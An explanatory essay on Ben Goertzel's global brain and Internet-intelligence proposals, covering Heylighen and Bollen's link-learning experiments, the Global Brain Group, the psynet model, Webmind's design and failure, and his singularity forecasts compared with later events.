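# Ben Goertzel on Internet intelligence and the Global Brain Group

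## The global brain idea and the email group of 1996

Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher, argued in the 1990s that the Internet could become a thinking system, and he started a company to write the software to make it one. His plan was one of the first concrete proposals for creating intelligence from a whole network of computers, at a time when no single machine came near the computing power of a human brain.

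The plan belongs to a family of ideas about the global brain, an intelligence spread over the world's people, computers and the links between them. Francis Heylighen, a researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things) at the Free University of Brussels, described it in *The Global Brain FAQ*. The FAQ is part of Principia Cybernetica Web, a website on cybernetic philosophy that he helped start in 1993. In his account, the network already processes information, solves problems and learns new connections, and nobody is in charge of it because the thinking happens in all its parts at once.

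### Where the idea came from

People have compared society to a body since ancient Greece, but the comparison with a brain came much later. According to Heylighen's history of the subject, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer called society an organism but did not give it a brain. Spencer argued that consciousness sits in one small part of an animal's body, whereas every member of a society has it. In 1938 the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", which was more like a memory than a mind. He meant a permanent world encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date and anyone could consult. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest whose main works came out only after his death in 1955, wrote of the noosphere, a layer of thought and communication around the planet. He expected humanity to reach a shared "super-consciousness"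 through it.

The computer scientist Valentin Turchin gave Teilhard's mystical vision a more definite form in his book *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), where he introduced the metasystem transition, the step at which wholes become parts of a larger whole. The cells of an animal, for example, have lost most of the independence of free-living cells, and the animal as a whole governs when they grow and what they do. Goertzel (2000), in *The Principia Cybernetica Project*, explains that such a transition happens when a system becomes coherent enough to begin controlling its parts. Turchin expected human beings to become parts of a "super-being" in the same way. Heylighen thought they still had some way to go. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, he likened present-day humanity to a slime mould or a sponge, whose cells can live alone as well as together.

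The phrase "global brain" comes from Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, who used it as the title of a book in the early 1980s (Heylighen dates it to 1982 in his history and to 1983 in the FAQ). Russell gave computers a minor role. He thought humanity would wake up as a single system once enough people were in close enough contact, and he recommended meditation to speed this up. He argued that ten billion people might be the threshold for the next level of organisation, because a simple cell contains about ten billion atoms and the human cortex about ten billion nerve cells. Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995), in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, adopted this argument but counted computers as active processors of information alongside people. Heylighen called the numerical argument a coarse analogy that leaves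 open how and why a new level of organisation would appear.

### Two kinds of global brain

Goertzel came across Russell's book in a shop in the early 1980s and considered it good science fiction. Years later, after arriving at the idea of an intelligent Web on his own, he had to work out how it related to Russell's idea. In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, he answers by separating two things that the phrase "global brain" covers. The essay dates from about late 1996. A later repost labels it 2002, but in it Goertzel promises a software prototype for mid-1997 and describes Heylighen's email group as newly assembled.

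Goertzel's own subject was the "global Web mind", his term for the Internet itself becoming an intelligent system, at first separate from people. A person would interact with it from outside, through a computer terminal or a headset, much as one interacts with another person. He called Russell's version a "global societal mind", an intelligence that has human beings among its parts, each related to the whole as a cell is to an animal.

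Goertzel expected "Phase One", in which the Web would become intelligent on its own, to lead to "Phase Two", in which it would absorb most or all of humanity. He saw two ways for this to happen. People might join the Web physically, through brain implants or by copying their minds into computers. Or they might join it through their behaviour. As work and leisure moved online, more of what people did would enter the Web's memory, and the Web could influence them in turn by changing the computer environments in which they spent their time. He believed in the physical merger but admitted that it was "just an optimistic speculation", whereas he thought the global Web mind was within reach of the technology of 1996.

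### How Heylighen and Bollen wanted the Web to learn

In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, Heylighen reviews the main proposals, including a 1996 draft by Goertzel, and complains that none of them is very clear on how the network would learn, think or solve problems. He and his Brussels colleague Johan Bollen tried to supply that explanation.

They started from the resemblance between a link on a web page and an association in memory. The brain strengthens its associations with use; neuroscientists call this Hebb's rule, by which two nerve cells that fire in close succession become more strongly connected. The Web of 1996 had nothing of the kind. Its links stayed as their authors had made them, however well or badly they served readers. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, therefore gave every link a weight and let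 readers change the weights by browsing, under three rules:

- When a reader goes from page A to page B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- If the reader then goes on to page C, a link from A straight to C gains 0.5, even if no reader could see such a link before.
- Each step also adds 0.3 to the link in the opposite direction, on the assumption that if A has to do with B, then B has to do with A.

Each page displays only its strongest links. Bollen and Heylighen acknowledged that the figures of 0.5 and 0.3 were largely arbitrary. They wanted enough new links to appear to give readers a choice.

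This example uses three pages, called Bread, Yeast and Beer, and invented starting weights. Four readers, one after another, go from Bread to Yeast and then to Beer.

| Link | Weight at the start | Gain per reader | Weight after four readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread to Yeast | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Yeast to Beer | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Bread to Beer | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Yeast to Bread | 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Beer to Yeast | 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

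Suppose a link becomes visible at a weight of 2. After the fourth reader, the Bread page shows a link to Beer that nobody wrote. If a fifth reader clicks on it, it gains a full point. If readers don't find it useful, it gains little, and other links overtake it and push it down the list. A link can decline only in this way, because none of the three rules subtracts weight. The process can reduce a path of any length to a single click if it is repeated often enough.

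Learning of this sort improves the Web as a memory. In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen (1996) proposed bringing it closer to thought through spreading activation, a mechanism from the study of human memory in which an active concept activates the concepts linked to it. A search gives some pages a starting level of activation according to their relevance. Each page passes activation along its links in proportion to their weights, and a page that receives activation from several others adds the amounts together. The process stops when it finds a good enough answer or the activation becomes too weak.

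In the same illustration, if the weights are divided by ten, a link of weight 5 passes on half of a page's activation. This example leaves out the two links too weak to be visible. A search starts with 1 unit of activation on Bread. Yeast receives 0.5. Beer receives 0.2 directly and 0.25 through Yeast, for a total of 0.45, more than double what it would receive from the direct link alone.

Unlike keyword search, spreading activation can find a page that contains none of the words the user typed. Heylighen and Bollen gave the example of a dog that keeps licking mirrors. A keyword search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" would miss an explanation in a document about animals that like touching glass, but activation can spread from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching" and from "mirror" to "glass", and converge on that document. In Turchin's terms, they saw learning and thinking as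 successive metasystem transitions for the network, the same steps that nervous systems had taken in evolution.

Bollen and Heylighen tested the learning rules on a miniature web of 150 common English nouns, with random weights at the start. Volunteers from across the Internet saw a word with ten others listed beneath it, clicked on the one they most associated with it, and continued from that word. Two runs drew over 600 people each. At first the list under "mind" began with "table", "order" and "figure"; after 4,200 clicks across the network it began with "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". In the first run, which lacked the rule for reverse links, volunteers kept ending up in one dense cluster of words, and the links from words outside it developed little. Adding the rule eased the problem. The clusters of related words from the two runs overlapped by 76%, though the researchers did not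 think two runs were enough to prove the result stable.

Spreading activation worked on the same small network. On a demonstration page at Principia Cybernetica Web, the clues "paper" and "education" together led to "book". Heylighen judged that, within its 150 words, the network played a television word-guessing game about as well as a person.

This is good evidence that simple local rules can extract shared associations from a crowd of strangers, but much weaker evidence about the Web, since all 150 words sat on one server and none had a document attached. In the Principia Cybernetica Web FAQ, Heylighen explained that links between servers could learn only if the servers agreed on a common protocol, which would raise technical, economic and political problems. A central database of everyone's browsing, like those of the search engines, would avoid the need for a common protocol, but he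 disliked that solution because the global brain was supposed to have no centre.

### The Global Brain Group

On 27 June 1996, Heylighen added Goertzel's draft article "WorldWideBrain" to his reading list on the global brain, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Changes-Additions 1995-96* (1996). A page for a "Global Brain study group" followed on 4 October. In the newsletter of 6 November, preserved as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Sample Issue of 2-monthly PCP-news* (1996), Heylighen reported that the group had started its discussions. The group was an email list, first called the Global Brain Study Group and later the Global Brain Group.

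Accounts differ on who founded the group. Heylighen gave Goertzel equal credit. *Organizations Associated with Principia Cybernetica*, a 1999 page on Principia Cybernetica Web, names both men as founders, and so does the FAQ, with Heylighen as chair. Goertzel consistently credited Heylighen alone. In the 1996 essay he wrote that Heylighen had assembled the list, and that he had himself qualified for membership "only narrowly", because of a rough draft posted on his website. His later profile, *Francis Heylighen*, repeats that Heylighen founded the group. Goertzel's version deserves more weight on who set up the list, since he wrote it within months of the event and had nothing to gain by playing down his part. Heylighen may have meant only that Goertzel was there from the beginning.

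The narrow escape refers to the entry rule, which required members to have published something, on paper or online, about the emergence of an intelligent Web. About ten people qualified. Besides Heylighen, Bollen and Goertzel, they included Turchin and Russell, the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress, and the biologist Gregory Stock, whose book *Metaman* (1993) gives a cheerful account of technological society as a superorganism. With so few members there was little discussion, so they agreed to admit others whom they approved. Applicants sent Heylighen a form with at least half a page on their ideas about the global brain. The original members became a kind of steering committee for the wider list, which Goertzel still found "fairly quiet".

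The group held a workshop in Brussels in 2001. In 2012 its work passed to the Global Brain Institute, which the Free University's Centre Leo Apostel (CLEA) set up with a donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation (CLEA, *Themes and research groups*). The 2014 revision of Principia Cybernetica Web's *Subscription to the Global Brain mailing list* (1997) describes the institute as "formerly the Global Brain Group" and the list as its discussion forum.

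Bruce Edmonds, a researcher at Manchester Metropolitan University, kept a public archive of the early messages, but no copy seems to remain online. The fullest surviving record of the first months is Goertzel's 1996 essay, in which he quotes several messages at length.

Goertzel was most struck by how little the list's members disagreed. Nearly all of them expected the Web to organise itself, grow more complex, become intelligent as a whole and draw people in in some way. He took this as a sign that everyone who thought seriously about the question reached the same conclusions. A simpler explanation is that the list was open only to people who had already published on emerging Web intelligence, so most members were bound to believe in it. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they were right.

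Goertzel had hoped to use the list to work out the design of his own software, and was disappointed. He wrote that no member apart from Heylighen, Bollen and himself had seriously considered how to make the Web more intelligent on a technical level. Most assumed that commercial software developers would do it without help from theorists. Discussion kept drifting to philosophical questions about what the global brain would be like, whether it would be sane, and what would become of individual people inside it. Goertzel was not a neutral witness, since he had his own design to promote, but Heylighen made a similar complaint about the literature.

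The three members with technical proposals disagreed about how complex the design of a global brain needed to be. Heylighen and Bollen drew on neural networks and used a few simple rules. Goertzel wanted something more radical and was designing a program, Webmind, based on the psynet model, his general theory of mind.

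## How Goertzel proposed to turn the Internet into a mind

Goertzel set out his plan at length in *Creating Internet Intelligence* (2002). He hypothesizes that the world's computer networks will one day evolve into an autonomous intelligent system, and recommends ways for engineers to encourage and shape the change. After an opening chapter, the book has three parts. "Mind as Network" covers his definition of intelligence and the psynet model. "Reconceptualizing the Internet" treats the network as one large computer, as an economy and as an emerging global brain. "Building Internet Minds and Worlds" describes software, including Webmind and a companion system called Webworld.

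The book almost certainly grew out of *Wild Computing* (1999), a nine-chapter draft that Goertzel put on his website. Five of its chapter titles reappear in the book with little or no change, the draft's main title became part of the book's subtitle, and at least one passage is identical. Goertzel also explained the design in the 1996 essay and in another from April 2001, written just after his company failed.

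In the later essay, *The Webmind AI Engine* (2001), Goertzel defined intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment". This definition concerns only what a system does, so a network of computers can qualify as easily as a brain. Webmind's environment was the Internet, and its goals included conversing in simple English, learning what people wanted to know and predicting markets from the news. In the draft, Goertzel measured complexity by how much pattern a thing contains, and admitted that observers may disagree about what counts as a pattern. He therefore thought the definition useful only for comparing systems with similar goals and surroundings. This limit is a problem for a global Web mind, because there would be no similar system to compare it with.

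The phrase "wild computing" comes from a four-level scheme that Goertzel borrowed from the philosopher Kent Palmer and, in the draft, applied to the Internet. The bottom level consists of machines, cables and stored data, which change slowly. The second consists of processes, meaning running programs and messages in transit. The third consists of agents that operate across many machines and would not exist without the traffic between them. At the top, or "wild", level, a great many agents interact, each with its own partial view of the others, and patterns form that no single agent contains. Goertzel expected Internet intelligence to appear there. The scheme describes the network but does not explain how to get from one level to the next, so he relied on the psynet model for that.

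### A mind made of agents

In the psynet model, a mind consists of patterns, and it doesn't matter whether a brain or a computer carries them. The draft defines a pattern as a simpler representation of something. For example, the instruction "write 7 a million times" is a pattern in a string of a million sevens, because it is much shorter than the string.

The agents in a mind look for patterns in the outside world and in one another. They can also transform, create and destroy one another, which is why Goertzel first called them magicians. If every agent may soon change or disappear, the model has to explain how anything in a mind lasts. His answer was that some groups of agents keep rebuilding themselves. Goertzel (1999), in *Mind as Network and Emergence*, a chapter of the draft, gives an example with three agents:

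- A and B together produce C.
- B and C together produce A.
- A and C together produce B.

If one of the three disappears, the other two replace it, but if two disappear at once, the group cannot recover. Goertzel held that thoughts, feelings and beliefs are self-sustaining groups of this kind, which would explain how a belief can outlive the experience that prompted it.

A mind can't attend to everything, so the model also needs a rule for where attention goes. Goertzel took one from the American philosopher Charles S. Peirce, who thought that ideas spread to other ideas related to them. In the psynet model, an agent passes some of its attention to the agents with which it shares meaning. The meaning of a thing is the set of all patterns associated with it, and the draft has a formula for how much of it two things share:

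shared meaning = patterns associated with both ÷ patterns associated with either

Suppose a mind associates 10 patterns with "wolf" and 12 with "dog", and 6 of them are the same. There are 16 different patterns in all, so the shared meaning is 6 ÷ 16, or 0.375. If "piano" has 11 patterns and only 1 in common with "wolf", the figure is 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05. Attention that starts on "wolf" will tend to move to "dog". (The numbers here are invented.)

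Goertzel then claimed that the self-sustaining groups in any highly intelligent system arrange themselves into a dual network, which is both a hierarchy of control and a web of associations. His example of hierarchy was the visual cortex, where some regions detect lines, others combine lines into shapes, and others combine shapes into scenes. Control passes down a similar hierarchy when the idea of throwing a ball becomes plans for the arm and then commands to single muscles. Memory works by association instead, so thinking of one thing brings to mind another that resembles it.

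The two structures have to fit together because the same agents belong to both. Goertzel compared the result to a library catalogue that keeps reorganising itself, in which each topic has broader topics above it, narrower ones below it and related ones beside it. A new heading is useful only if the items under it are also closely related to one another. He claimed that a dual network of agents is both necessary and sufficient for a mind.

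In the 1996 essay, Goertzel wrote that the Web had neither structure to any significant extent. By the time of the draft, he saw the beginnings of both, with a hierarchy in the domain name system and a web of associations in the hyperlinks. But the domain name system only loosely fit his idea of a hierarchy in which higher levels build on and control lower ones, because domain names show who runs a site and little about its content.

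### Webmind

By 2001 Webmind had four general types of agent. Nodes stood for whole things, such as a text, a series of share prices or a concept. Links recorded relationships between nodes, such as similarity or membership of a category. "Stimulus" agents carried attention along the links, and "wanderers" travelled from node to node and built new links where they found a relationship. The programmers divided nodes into about a hundred types and links into a dozen.

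In the 1996 version of the design, each node represented a web page or a pattern found among pages. A new page would move around the network until it settled among pages with related content. Activation would then spread from it, and any node that became highly active would search for better links. A user's question went through much the same steps, according to the draft. The program made a node for the question, wanderers linked it to other nodes, activation spread, and the most active nodes became the answer.

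Heylighen and Bollen also used spreading activation, but they adjusted links based only on the paths readers took. Webmind would compare pages itself and create links that no reader had ever followed. It would also join or split nodes to form new concepts, and delete unimportant nodes to save memory.

Goertzel thought this forgetting explained why a mind needs to reason. A mind that has kept only the general statements "birds fly" and "flying objects can fall" has to infer that birds can fall, whereas one with a perfect memory of birds could look up a case of a bird falling out of the air. Webmind had separate processes for drawing such inferences from its existing links.

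### From a program to a whole Web

A copy of Webmind running on one company's machines would only use the Web, and Goertzel insisted that no number of such copies would make the Web itself intelligent. In the 1996 essay he distinguished the global Web mind from what he called the Active Web, a network full of clever agents carrying out tasks for their owners. The Web is the home of such an agent, he wrote, but the agent does its thinking on one computer or a small local network. He compared a random population of agents to a heap of randomly wired cortical columns, the small processing units of the brain's outer layer, which nobody would expect to work as a cortex. The agents had to be organised so that their separate activities combined to produce perception, memory and thought for the whole network.

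Nobody controls the Web, however, so nobody could impose such an organisation on it. Goertzel proposed that websites install Webmind one by one. Each "MindSite" would pass activation to other sites and send its wanderers to search them for links, as though all the sites were parts of a single program.

He used two Australian universities to show how such sites might acquire a self-image. The University of Western Australia's site (site A) can't hold a full copy of the University of South Australia's (site B), so it keeps a short index of what site B contains. It also keeps a record of the pages that site B has sent to it. Site A then compares the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that it finds this:

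| Subject | Share of site B's own pages | Share of the pages site B sends to site A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 40% | 10% | −30 |
| Engineering | 30% | 80% | +50 |
| Law | 30% | 10% | −20 |

Site B uses site A mainly for engineering. The difference column is site A's estimate of how it looks to site B. With this estimate, site A can direct site B's wanderers to its engineering pages first when they arrive.

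Site A repeats the comparison for every site and group of users it deals with, and adds its own index of itself. Together these make up its self-image. Goertzel expected the many versions to fall into a few clusters, which he called subselves, each with its own way of handling requests. He noted that his own website would have three, because its visitors came for his theories of mind, his science fiction or his pages about the actress Julie Delpy.

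The procedure is clear enough to program, but calling the result a "self" overstates it, since a bookshop that tracks what each customer orders could make the same calculation. The method is also hard to extend to the Web as a whole, which has no other Webs to interact with. Goertzel raised this difficulty and suggested that human society could take their place.

### The case against a supercomputer

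Goertzel wanted to use the whole Internet because, he wrote, the best single machines of 1996 did not come close to matching even a chicken's brain. This left the results of every AI experiment in doubt, since a method that worked on a small problem might fail on a real one, and a failure could be due to the computer being too small. He also expected threshold effects, in which a process that is inefficient in a small system becomes much more efficient above a certain size.

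Goertzel argued against the obvious alternative, building a very large machine, because its chips would soon fall behind newer ones. If engineers started wiring together 100,000 of the best chips available in 1996, and took three years to design, build and test the machine, it would be only as powerful as 25,000 new chips when it was finished in 1999, because chip speed doubles about every 18 months. By 2002, it would be only as powerful as 6,250 new chips (Goertzel wrote "around 6,500"). An open network would keep improving because its members would go on adding newer computers.

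The arithmetic is sound, but it is an argument against slow construction. A machine that takes less time to build loses less of its value, and chips on the Internet age at the same rate as chips in a laboratory. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI assembled a machine with 100,000 Nvidia processors in Memphis, which it says took 122 days. At the rate of progress Goertzel assumed, the machine would still be equivalent to about 86,000 new chips when finished. xAI could build so quickly because it bought standard processors, whereas Goertzel had included the time needed to design the machine.

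His other figures cast doubt on a bolder claim in the same essay, that the computers on the Web already had enough combined power for human-level intelligence. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion or more neurons and that one workstation could simulate hundreds of them in a very simplified form. Even at nearly a thousand neurons per workstation, simulating a brain would take over 100 million workstations, and the Internet of 1996 had between 10 and 20 million host computers. He thought a realistic model of a single neuron would take up a whole workstation, which makes the shortfall far greater.

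Another problem, Goertzel accepted in the draft, was that Internet links were too slow for distant machines to share one train of thought. For the time being, he wrote, each mind would have to live on a fast office network, and the Internet would hold a society of such minds. The 2001 essay has the same arrangement on a larger scale. Clusters of powerful AI servers, each cluster an individual mind, would supply intelligence to commercial websites and hand out work to ordinary computers. Goertzel (2002), in *An Initial Architecture for Internet Intelligence*, the book's last chapter, calls this stage the "Intelligent Internet" and places it between the network of the time and a distant fusion of people and computers. This is more modest than the 1996 idea that every web page might act like a cluster of neurons.

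Webworld, a lighter relative of Webmind, was the system for using the ordinary computers. It could run on a home PC with little memory and a slow connection. Webmind would send it jobs that needed a lot of computing but no quick reply, especially learning new procedures for perceiving, acting and thinking. *Webworld* (Goertzel and Bugaj, 2002), a chapter of the book, approaches the subject through artificial life, in which programs move about and interact but, more like animals than people, can't reason in complex ways or use language well.

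Developers of the leading AI models in 2025 and 2026 have mostly taken the route Goertzel advised against, training their largest models in dedicated data centres. Processors that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, so these centres connect tens or hundreds of thousands of them with fast private cables. Training over the public Internet is possible on a smaller scale. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used machines across three continents to train a language model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), compared with 405 billion in Meta's largest model that year. In 2025 Prime Intellect refined an existing model of 32 billion parameters by having scattered machines produce trial answers for it to learn from. This division of labour is close to Webworld's, because the remote machines do work that can tolerate a delay. However, the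 contributors used powerful AI processors, whereas Goertzel had hoped to use millions of home PCs.

### A reviewer's complaint and the missing tests

Carl Henning Reschke, of the University of Witten/Herdecke in Germany, reviewed *Creating Internet Intelligence* for a journal of social simulation in 2005. He found it "refreshingly well written" and easy for newcomers to follow, though some parts seemed merely stuck together. He preferred Goertzel's account of emergence, the appearance of patterns in a whole that its parts lack, to his own attempt in the same journal.

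Reschke's main criticism was that Goertzel often alluded to evolution but never discussed it explicitly. Reschke wanted to know what would happen when people merged software "brains" that had developed separately, and thought evolutionary principles might affect the design and its chances of success.

Goertzel devoted a section of the 1999 draft to evolution. In it, an agent is fit if new patterns appear when it is considered together with its neighbours. Agents that fit badly are more likely to move, and each move also rearranges the hierarchy, so the mind tries out new combinations as it reorganizes its memory. But this account covers only evolution within one mind. An engineer couldn't use it to predict what would happen when thousands of independently built agents met on the Internet, which was the more pressing case for a plan to make the Internet intelligent.

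A more basic weakness is the lack of evidence for the psynet model. Goertzel wrote in 1996 that nobody had demonstrated it "in any specific and definitive way", though he considered it consistent with everything known about the mind. That is weak support, because a theory general enough to fit brains, robots and websites may rule out very little. He also wrote that the Webmind design proved a truly intelligent Web system was possible, but he defined intelligence by the psynet model's own criteria, so the argument assumes the model is correct.

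The draft proposes one real test, which is to delete the node for an abstract category from a running Webmind and see whether the system produces something similar again. The model implies that it should, since the ideas in a mind are supposed to be self-sustaining. Goertzel expected that it would but gave no result.

The 2001 software could not settle the larger question. Goertzel reported that his team had written code for all the main processes, but that the program was probably too slow and used too much memory to run all of it. For the same reason, the team had not tried every process in realistic conditions or in interesting combinations. According to the psynet model, intelligence comes from many processes working together on the same network, so running them together was the most important experiment, and the team had not been able to do it.

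## How the global brain was to lead to AGI and the singularity

By April 2001, Goertzel expected that a program would first become intelligent on a cluster of computers and then make the Internet intelligent as it spread. He called such a program "real AI" and later artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across many domains, as people do. He expected this to lead finally to the singularity, a point at which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast to predict.

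### From one mind to a global one

In his April 2001 essay, Goertzel described the path as a series of metasystem transitions. Simple software objects would combine into modules, such as one for language and one for reasoning, and the modules would combine into a mind. Webmind was supposed to reach this stage. Two more transitions would then lead to a global brain.

First the Internet would become a global Web mind. AI systems working for websites, companies, governments and individual users would interact so intensively that they formed "something halfway between a society of AI's and an emergent mind". Goertzel suggested recognising the change by how the Internet was best explained. In 2001 the best explanation of an event on the Internet referred to some part of it, such as a website or an email virus. Once the global Web mind existed, the best explanation of any part would refer to the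 whole. Biologists similarly explain a puddle of paramecia cell by cell, but an animal as a single body.

This is a weak test of intelligence, because a stock market crash is also easier to explain through the market as a whole than through any single trade, and few people conclude from this that the market is intelligent.

Goertzel expected the economy to change too. AI programs would forecast prices and find groups of buyers with similar tastes. Producers and consumers would use this information to bargain directly, leaving information dealers as the only middlemen.

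People would then fuse with the global Web mind, as in "Phase Two" of the 1996 essay. Goertzel now imagined an AI system that would take in every thought a person put into words, develop it, and connect it with what others had said or were likely to say.

Goertzel's plan for the following five years was an "intelligent Internet", in which clusters of AI servers would direct the other machines. Some clusters would sell intelligence to any business, to help its commercial servers with tasks such as sales and stock control. Others would serve only one company, such as one for Yahoo's portal. "Dumb" home computers would only use these services, while "smart" ones would also adapt them to their owners and run Webworld or something like it.

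The part about selling intelligence was a good forecast. In 2026 many websites and apps rely on AI models that run in a few companies' data centres, and the owners of those websites and apps pay for what they use. But the data centres don't send harder computations out to home PCs, and the models don't form a single mind.

### Four steps to the singularity

Goertzel expected the same program to bring about the singularity, in four steps:

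1. Someone, most likely his own team, builds a fairly intelligent AI that people can teach and talk to.
2. People teach it about programming languages, algorithms and data structures.
3. It learns to write, optimise and rewrite simple programs.
4. Once it has enough experience of software engineering and enough knowledge of mathematics and AI, it starts to improve itself.

The last step would begin a "hard takeoff", a rapid rise to superhuman intelligence through self-improvement. Goertzel expected the rise to take a few years, whereas others talked of minutes.

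His caution came from working on Webmind. For Webmind, improving itself would mean learning a new procedure, and learning procedures already used more computing power than any other task. He also argued that an intelligent program has to be complicated, because it needs many specialised structures to get by on limited resources, and that a complicated program is hard to understand and improve.

Webmind would also need a usable view of its own code, which was written in Java. Goertzel hoped to get this from a supercompiler, a tool that analyses how a program runs and rewrites it to run faster. Turchin had invented the technique, and friends of Goertzel's at the company Supercompilers were building a version for Java. Webmind would need knowledge of algorithms too. Goertzel suspected that computer science papers would be hard for it to read, so people might have to write out the basics in Mizar,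 a formal language for mathematics.

These are good reasons to expect the first improvements to be difficult, but they don't show how fast the later ones would come. In a second version of the essay, in *Webmind*, Goertzel (2001) wrote that each improvement would make the program better at improving itself, so its intelligence would grow exponentially. He admitted that he did not know the rate and gave no figure for it, and he described "a few years" as his intuition. To illustrate, suppose that superhuman intelligence requires a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings. The process would take a little over three years if each doubling took four months, and ten hours if each took an hour.

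Goertzel contrasted his view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that aimed to bring about the singularity and make it go well for humanity. According to Goertzel's *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), Yudkowsky thought a takeoff within hours or minutes was most likely.

They also seemed to disagree about when an AI should start modifying itself. As Goertzel understood him, Yudkowsky wanted this to happen early on, as the best way to make the AI fairly intelligent in the first place. Goertzel wanted to build and teach the AI first. He objected that a small self-modifying program is easy to write but isn't intelligent, and that expecting it to become so was like trying to repeat the evolution of life on Earth. But he found Yudkowsky's writings unclear on the point and was "not 100% sure" that early self-modification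 was the wrong approach.

The AI of the 2020s has developed in roughly the order Goertzel described. Language models became good at conversation and programming before they began to do a growing share of the research at the companies that make them. But those companies trained them on enormous amounts of text, whereas Goertzel planned to raise a "Baby Webmind" much as parents raise a child. Its teachers would have a chat window, a way to enter their own emotions, and buttons to reward and punish it.

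Goertzel connected the singularity to the global brain only briefly. He wrote that once Webmind could improve itself, the global brain would become superintelligent, and people would be "swept up" into it as its parts. He did not explain how one program's improvements would spread through a network with millions of owners.

### The rise and fall of Webmind Inc.

Webmind Inc. began with Goertzel's vision of a global brain. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, a history he wrote a week after the company closed, Goertzel (2001) recalls that Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, found his fiction on the Web in late 1996 and was intrigued by an article about this vision. He moved back to the United States from Australia in early 1997 to work with her. They founded the company that year as Intelligenesis and later renamed it. He believed that no single person could build the global brain,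 but that creating a real AI was one way to "seed" it.

Pazer's family provided the first money in early 1998, enough for a few months. A column in the *Wall Street Journal* then attracted wealthy readers as investors, and venture capital followed. In his CV, Goertzel puts the total at $21 million.

Goertzel decided early on that a global team should seed the global brain, so he hired people wherever he found them, from Siberia to New Zealand. The Brazilian office had 60 of the company's 130 staff at one point, and the AI project had about 50 scientists and engineers at its peak. In hindsight, he would have hired fewer isolated individuals and built small local teams.

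Twice the team thought it had nearly succeeded. In 1999 the modules seemed to be coming together, but the software had become so complex that the programmers had to rewrite its core. At the end of 2000 they had written nearly all the code and were ready to start teaching the program. Version 0.5, completed at the start of 2001, combined all the modules and ran across many machines, but was hundreds of times too slow for serious teaching. It also had hundreds of settings that affected one another, and the team couldn't run enough experiments to find good values for them. The system had over 750,000 lines of Java by then, and a Brazilian engineer responded to the problems by rewriting the most critical parts in about 5,000 lines of C, a faster language.

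Meanwhile the company needed income. It sold a program that predicted financial markets partly from the news and another that sorted documents into categories. Both used pieces of the AI project's technology, but neither ran the full AI. When technology shares collapsed, many potential customers stopped buying. An overseas media company that had promised to invest then withdrew after eight months of negotiations. In its bankruptcy notice, Webmind Inc. said the investor withdrew while the two sides were arranging to transfer the money. Webmind failed in late March 2001 and closed on 2 April.

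Goertzel blamed bad luck and poor marketing, among other things, and wished he had raised five years of funding at the start. More money would have given the team time to speed up the software, but a faster version might still not have been intelligent.

### The forecasts and what happened

The April 2001 essays include several forecasts with dates. The table counts from the month of publication. Its date for self-rewriting is approximate because Goertzel wrote only "another couple years".

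| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A first version that knows what it is, converses and learns from experience, in 18 to 24 months | October 2002 to April 2003 | Not achieved |
| A program that can rewrite its own code to become more intelligent | About 2005 | Not achieved |
| An intelligent Internet run by clusters of AI servers, in five years | 2006 | Not achieved by then; partly resembles the AI services of the 2020s |
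| A global Web mind, in no more than ten years | April 2011 | Not achieved |

Even the expected date of the program's first version varied. The other version of the essay gives 9 to 24 months, while according to the company's notice the program had been due in mid-2002.

The forecast for the first version assumed that Goertzel's team would find new funding quickly, but the team found nothing on the previous scale. By June he was looking for investors in a new company that would apply Webmind's technology to data on genes and proteins (Goertzel, 2001, *Cognitive Bioscience*). Lack of money can't fully explain why the forecast was wrong, because he had also been too optimistic in 1999 and 2000, when he had a large team and investors to pay for it.

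Goertzel made his ten-year forecast while acknowledging that nobody could really tell how far off the global Web mind was. He wrote that it would be "cowardly" not to give an estimate. By 2011 billions of people were using search engines and social networks, but separate companies ran these services, and none had general intelligence that could be combined into a global mind.

A program that could hold a general conversation reached a mass audience in November 2022, when the company OpenAI released ChatGPT. That was about twenty years after Goertzel's date for the first version. ChatGPT was based on a very large neural network trained to predict text, not on the psynet model.

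### Mindplexes

After Webmind, Goertzel and some of his former colleagues started again with a system called Novamente. By 2003 they had a 2,000-page design and about 50,000 lines of code, which covered roughly a quarter of the design. In his 2003 essay *Mindplexes*, Goertzel reused his plan for the intelligent Internet almost unchanged but gave more thought to what kind of mind a global brain would be.

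A "mindplex", a word Yudkowsky suggested to Goertzel, is a mind made of other minds. The group and its members are all powerful, and each has its own awareness and controls itself. Goertzel did not count an individual person as a mindplex, because the parts of a healthy human mind serve the whole. He also excluded present-day societies, because their members think far better than the group does. A mindplex would fall between the two, and he used the idea to answer the common fear that people would become mere neurons. He thought humans were too complex for that role, and that belonging to a mindplex need be no more oppressive than belonging to a social group.

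He expected AI systems to form mindplexes more easily than people, because they could exchange parts of their minds directly. But in Novamente, as in Webmind, an idea's meaning lay mostly in its links to other ideas, so sending one idea accurately could require sending the whole mind. To solve this, he proposed a shared language called Psynese. A server would hold standard versions of a community's most important ideas, and a Novamente could refer to these instead of sending its own. If its idea of "dangerous" differed from the standard one, for example, it could send its own version, explained in terms of other standard ideas.

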